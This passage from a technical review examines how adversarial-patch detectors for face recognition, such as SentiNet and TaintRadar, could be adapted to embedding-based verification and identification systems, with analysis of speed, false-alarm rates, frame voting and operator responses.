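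Other researchers want a single model to detect every kind of face attack. *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning* (2025) divides attacks into physical ones, which happen in front of the camera, and digital ones, which alter an existing image. It puts adversarial attacks in the digital group. Printed adversarial spectacles belong in both groups, so a benchmark arranged this way could easily leave them out.

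### What each method needs and assumes

The table compares the later methods with SentiNet and TaintRadar.

| Method | What it needs | Assumption it drops | Assumption it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jujutsu | Gradients, clean photographs and a trained image generator | A coarse heatmap can isolate the patch | The patch fits inside one box of a set size |
| PatchCleanser | Many extra runs of the network, but no gradients or training | The patch stands out on a heatmap or works on other faces | One mask can cover the patch, and the face stays recognisable under two masks |
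| RADAP | A trained segmenter and a face network trained with holes | The patch stands out on a heatmap or works on other faces | New patches resemble the training patches |
| DIFFender | A pretrained diffusion model and a few attacked images for tuning | The patch stands out on a heatmap or works on other faces | The patch looks out of place to the diffusion model |
| AmI | Access to the network's neurons and photographs with marked facial features | The patch is compact or works on other faces | The attack works mainly through neurons not tied to facial features |
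| EAD and REIN-EAD | Training in a 3D simulation and several views of each face | One photograph is enough, and the system has a list of names | The camera can move, and real faces behave like simulated ones |
| FMA-Net | Training, plus depth and infrared sensors | The detector can see the patch's effect on the recognition network | The patch's material looks different from skin or ordinary glasses |

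## What would it take to run such a detector on a working face recognition system?

Chou et al. tested SentiNet, and Li et al. tested TaintRadar, on networks that choose a name from a fixed list. Many working systems compare embeddings instead, so an operator can enrol a new employee by storing one more embedding, without retraining the network. Nobody appears to have tested either detector on such a system. An operator would first have to adapt the detector, then measure how long it takes to run and how often it raises false alarms, and decide what should happen after an alarm.

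### Fixed lists and stored faces

In *FACESEC*, Tong, Chen and colleagues call fixed-list systems closed-set and systems that compare embeddings open-set. They attacked versions of the same networks in both settings. The table shows how often dodging attacks succeeded when the attacker knew neither the network's design nor its training data, and so had to make the patches on substitute networks.

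| Network | Attack | Closed-set | Open-set |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace | Spectacles | 23% | 79% |
| VGGFace | Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 5% | 56% |
| VGGFace | Face mask | 26% | 67% |
| FaceNet | Spectacles | 13% | 54% |
| FaceNet | Stickers on cheeks and forehead | 1% | 13% |
| FaceNet | Face mask | 30% | 62% |

All the patches worked better against the open-set versions, but the tasks differed. A patch in the closed-set test had to make the system choose a different one of 100 names, while in the open-set test it only had to push the similarity between two photographs of one person below a threshold, which is probably easier. Tong and colleagues didn't test any patch detectors, so their results show that embedding systems need protection, but not whether these detectors provide it.

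### Searching a list of enrolled people

For identification, the detector can use the similarity to each stored face in place of the logit and rank the faces by similarity. If the operator stores several photographs of each person, the detector should rank people by their most similar photograph. Otherwise, five photographs of the same person could fill the first five places.

SentiNet then needs only small changes. It can paste the suspicious region onto test faces and count how many now match the same enrolled person. Its noise control uses the network's confidence, which an embedding network doesn't provide. It could instead use the similarity between each test face with the noise and the same face without it.

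TaintRadar is harder to adapt. Its first heatmap uses softened probabilities, which work well when logits differ by several points. Cosine similarities usually differ by less than one. Suppose 1,000 people are enrolled, and a photograph has a similarity of 0.7 to Anna and 0 to everyone else. With TaintRadar's temperature of 2, Anna's softened probability is 0.14%. Multiplying all the similarities by 20 first would raise it to 52%. The operator would have to choose this multiplier, which affects how much the heatmap concentrates on the people with the next-highest similarities.

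A more serious problem is that TaintRadar finds the patch by looking for a region that suppresses many labels. Someone attacking a fixed-list network has a reason to suppress other labels, because doing so raises the target's probability. In Tong and colleagues' formula for impersonation on an open-set system, the attacker only minimises the distance between the wearer's embedding and the target's, and the formula doesn't include the other enrolled people. Moving the embedding towards the target's should lower its similarity to the wearer and to people unlike the target, but it may raise its similarity to people who resemble the target. The suppression maps might therefore have much less in common than they do on VGG-Face.

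The wearer may also not be enrolled. Covering the frames then can't bring the right name to the top, and the K people whose similarity rises most may resemble the wearer mostly by chance. But Anna should fall a long way in the ranking once the frames are hidden, because without them the wearer looks no more like her than any other stranger does. The removal test could therefore work well on a large database if the detector can still find the frames.

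### Heatmaps for embeddings

Both detectors also need a heatmap. Grad-CAM can compute one from the similarity to the closest stored face, which *Canonical Saliency Maps* also uses for its own maps, but the heatmap may be poor.

In *Towards A Comprehensive Visual Saliency Explanation Framework for AI-based Face Recognition Systems*, Lu, Xu and Ebrahimi (2024) adapted Grad-CAM in this way and compared it with eight other methods on ArcFace. One of their tests removes the pixels a map marks as most important, a few at a time, and averages the network's accuracy over the steps. With a good map, accuracy drops sharply in the early steps, so a lower score is better. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, Grad-CAM scored 50.0%, the worst of the nine, and the researchers' own method, CorrRISE, scored 23.4%.

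CorrRISE needs no gradients. It makes 1,000 copies of a face, covers ten random squares in each and records how similar each copy is to the photograph being compared with it. For each pixel, it then computes the correlation between the pixel being visible and the similarity. A positive correlation means that the pixel supports the match. The system can compare the embeddings of the same 1,000 copies with any number of enrolled people, so maps for another dozen people would need no more runs of the network.

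The same three researchers also developed a gradient method, FGGB, which they describe in *Explainable Face Verification via Feature-Guided Gradient Backpropagation* (2024). It computes one map G_k for each of the N numbers in the embedding, scales the maps to a common size and adds them up. If a and b are the two embeddings and t is the decision threshold, the weight of map k is:

w_k = a_k · b_k / (|a| |b|) − t / N

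The weights sum to cos(a, b) − t, the margin by which the pair passes or fails, so the map explains the decision as well as the similarity. In a comparison using the same kind of removal test, FGGB scored 24.2%, about the same as CorrRISE's 24.5%. *Efficient Explainable Face Verification based on Similarity Score Argument Backpropagation* (2023) also builds the threshold into a gradient method.

These methods also produce dissimilarity maps, which show the image regions that count against a match. In CorrRISE's examples, the maps highlighted hats, masks and another person's face covering part of the picture. A detector might use such a map to choose a region to test after a dodging attack, when the system has returned no name. But the maps also highlight ordinary hats and masks, and none of these papers tested adversarial patches.

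Some newer face networks have no convolutional layers for Grad-CAM to use. *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025) cites several studies of vision transformers, which divide an image into small squares and let each square exchange information with the others. A developer can arrange the outputs for the squares in a grid and treat them as feature maps, but has to choose the layer carefully. If the network's answer depends on a single summary output, the other outputs of the last layer don't affect it, so their gradients are zero. Information from an adversarial patch may also have spread to other squares by the last layer. Dutta and Zhang computed Grad-CAM maps for Swin Transformers, but a detector that uses such maps would need its own tests on faces.

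### One-to-one verification

TaintRadar has nothing to rank in verification, where a phone or passport gate compares a single pair of faces. The detector could instead check whether the pair still matches after it covers the suspicious region. In an invented example, the match threshold is 0.40. Ben's adversarial frames give him a similarity of 0.46 to Anna, which drops to 0.15 when the detector covers them. The real Anna, in thick glasses and poor light, has a similarity of 0.52, which drops to 0.37 after the same test. Both scores are now below the threshold, so the check would raise a false alarm on Anna.

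Adding other people's faces would help. Suppose the operator keeps the embeddings of 1,000 volunteers, and none has a similarity above 0.25 to the covered photograph of Anna. Anna's stored face still ranks first at 0.37. In Ben's case, many volunteers may score above 0.15, which would push Anna's stored face down the ranking. The extra comparisons take almost no time, but the operator would have to choose the volunteers and set a new threshold for the ranking change.

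SentiNet's transplant test could work without a ranking, by pasting the region onto 100 other faces and counting how many now match Anna's stored face. This would still catch only patches that work on many people, and attackers have little reason to make spectacle frames that do. In Tong and colleagues' closed-set tests, frames made for a single photograph fooled VGGFace 99% of the time, while frames made to work on 20 photographs fooled it 23% of the time.

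### Comparing the face with a stored photograph

In verification, the system also has a reference photograph of the claimed person, which neither detector uses. *Detection of Adversarial Facial Accessory Presentation Attacks Using Local Face Differential* (2024) describes a detector that compares regions of the suspected face with the same regions of the reference photograph, and combines the differences to decide whether the person is wearing an adversarial accessory.

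If Ben wears spectacles that make him match Anna, his nose, mouth and jaw are still his own. A detector that compares those regions separately may detect that they don't match Anna's, even though the whole-face embedding does. It doesn't need a universal patch, a list of names or a heatmap that locates the frames.

The researchers built a database covering several kinds of attack, accessory, lighting and camera. They report that their method also worked on kinds missing from its training data, and that it outperformed existing detectors of adversarial images and presentation attacks. For one-to-one checks, their method seems a more natural starting point than adapting TaintRadar, but it needs a stored photograph. A passport chip contains one, but many other systems keep only embeddings, partly for privacy. An attacker who knows about the detector could also try to fool the regional comparison,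 for example with a mask that covers the nose, mouth and jaw.

### Where the detector runs and how long it takes

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes a working system as having three stages. An anti-spoofing model looks for fakes such as printed photographs, a quality check rejects bad images, and a matching model identifies the person. SentiNet and TaintRadar would have to run after matching, because they need an identity to test. The anti-spoofing stage alone isn't a reliable safeguard, since Cao and colleagues got printed portraits through the whole pipeline in 88% of attempts just by changing the colour of the light.

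SentiNet is slow mainly because it searches each picture for segments. Chou and colleagues measured about 2 seconds for that search, 0.4 seconds for Grad-CAM and 2.5 seconds for running the network on the test images, or 4.9 seconds in total. Their published total is about 2.5 seconds because they attributed the last figure to their software and replaced it with an expected 0.1 seconds. Li and colleagues timed their own version of SentiNet at 7.73 seconds per image.

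On the same computer, TaintRadar took about 79 milliseconds with K set to 9, and about 4 milliseconds more for each additional label. With the K of 13 that Li and colleagues used for faces, it would take roughly 95 milliseconds. Checking a million photographs one after another would take about 26 hours with TaintRadar and 89 days with SentiNet.

Chou and colleagues consider 2.5 seconds acceptable for face recognition. That delay might be acceptable at a passport gate, but it would annoy someone unlocking a phone, and a busy surveillance camera would need many processors. A system that controls a door could save time by checking only the photographs it is about to accept, since an impersonation attack does no harm if the door stays shut. An embedding version of TaintRadar would lose much of its speed advantage if it used CorrRISE, which runs the network 1,000 times per photograph.

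### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose a million people present their faces to a system, and one in 10,000 is an attacker whose spectacles fool it. At the rates Li and colleagues measured for digital spectacles on VGG-Face, TaintRadar would catch about 73 of the 100 attackers (73.42%). It would also flag about 55,000 of the 999,900 honest people (5.5%), so only about one alarm in 750 would be real.

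In general, if attacks make up a share π of presentations:

share of alarms that are real = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

| Successful attacks | Attackers caught per million | False alarms per million | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,342 | 54,450 | 11.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 734 | 54,945 | 1.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 73 | 54,995 | 0.13% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes between the rows because almost everyone is honest in all three. For half the alarms to be real at a rate of one attack in 10,000, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.007%, or one false alarm in 13,600 people, without any loss of detection. To be 95% confident that the FPR was that low, an operator would need to test about 41,000 independent clean photographs without a single false alarm, compared with the 200 that Li and colleagues tested.

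### Voting over several frames

Li and colleagues' suggestion of combining five consecutive frames could also reduce false alarms. If TaintRadar raised an alarm only when it flagged at least three of the five, and the frames were independent, the new rates would follow from the binomial formula:

P = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Setting p to 0.7342 gives a TPR of about 88%, and setting it to 0.055 gives an FPR of about 0.15%. In the example above, the detector would catch 88 attackers and raise about 1,500 false alarms instead of 55,000, so one alarm in 18 would be real.

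But consecutive frames aren't independent. At 30 frames per second, five of them cover only a sixth of a second, so whatever caused a false alarm in the first frame is probably still there in the fifth.

For example, suppose that 5% of honest people trigger the detector in every frame, perhaps because of heavy glasses, and that the others trigger it in about 0.5% of frames. The average FPR is still 5.5%. Voting removes nearly all of the second group's alarms but none of the first group's, so the FPR after voting is 5% and the operator still has 50,000 false alarms. Voting also doesn't help with attacks that the detector misses in every frame.

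Li and colleagues didn't report results for voting across frames on faces, so its real benefit there is unknown. An operator could make the frames less alike by spreading them over several seconds and asking the person to turn their head. The operator should also measure error rates per visit instead of per frame.

The rule for accepting a match also matters. If a door opens on the first matching frame, spectacles that work in only 5% of frames, as one researcher's did in Li and colleagues' video test, would have about a 64% chance of opening it within 20 independent frames. Requiring the same identity in most frames would stop nearly all such weak attacks, even without the patch detector.

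### What an alarm should trigger

With so many false alarms, an operator can't treat each one as an attempted break-in. A better first response is to ask the person to remove glasses, hats and masks and look at the camera again. An honest person should match without the accessory, while an impostor loses the pattern that made the attack work. At 55,000 false alarms per million visits, one visitor in 18 has to stop for a second photograph. If each photograph takes ten seconds, these stops take up about 153 hours of people's time.

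An attacker could improve their chances by taking another photograph with the glasses still on. If TaintRadar misses 26.6% of successful attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting past it within three tries. The system should therefore record recent alarms and limit the number of attempts.

Some people can't take off a medical dressing, and others won't remove a religious head covering in public, so the operator also needs an alternative such as a PIN or a check by staff. Staff may not be nearby, though, since Cao and colleagues note that most access control systems run unattended. People with dressings or head coverings may also trigger more false alarms than others, and the operator should measure whether they do before installation.

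Chou and colleagues suggest another response, in which the system covers the suspicious region, runs the network again and reports the new label. That label could help investigators identify who was wearing the patch. But it would be a poor basis for opening a door, because the covered area may include the eyes and the wearer may not be enrolled.

None of this helps much with dodging on a surveillance camera, because the person isn't cooperating and the system may have no match to test. Leonenkova and colleagues made a commercial camera fail to recognise enrolled users, but they didn't test the manufacturer's own defences, so it isn't known whether any would have raised an alarm.

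### What a test certificate covers

ISO/IEC 30107-3 is an international standard for testing presentation attack detection. *Detection of Adversarial Facial Accessory Presentation Attacks Using Local Face Differential* treats adversarial accessories as presentation attacks and cites the 2017 edition, so the standard's methods can probably be used for them. But the standard mainly describes how to measure and report errors, and a laboratory has to choose which objects to test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also tests presentation attack detection software. A good result in either kind of test is evidence that the software detects adversarial patches only if the test included them, so a buyer should ask which objects it used.

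The standard's attack error rate also differs from the rates in the TaintRadar paper because it covers every attack presentation, including those that wouldn't have fooled the matching model. In Li and colleagues' digital spectacle test, 22 of the 1,000 attempts didn't fool the network. If TaintRadar flagged none of those, its error rate under the standard would be 28.2% instead of 26.6%.

The buyer should also ask which network the laboratory used to make the patterns. In Tong and colleagues' closed-set tests, spectacles made with full knowledge of the largest ArcFace network fooled it 98% of the time, but those made without any knowledge of it fooled it only 3% of the time. A laboratory that printed a published pattern and tried it on an unrelated product might see every attack fail, even if the product had no defence against patches made for its own network.
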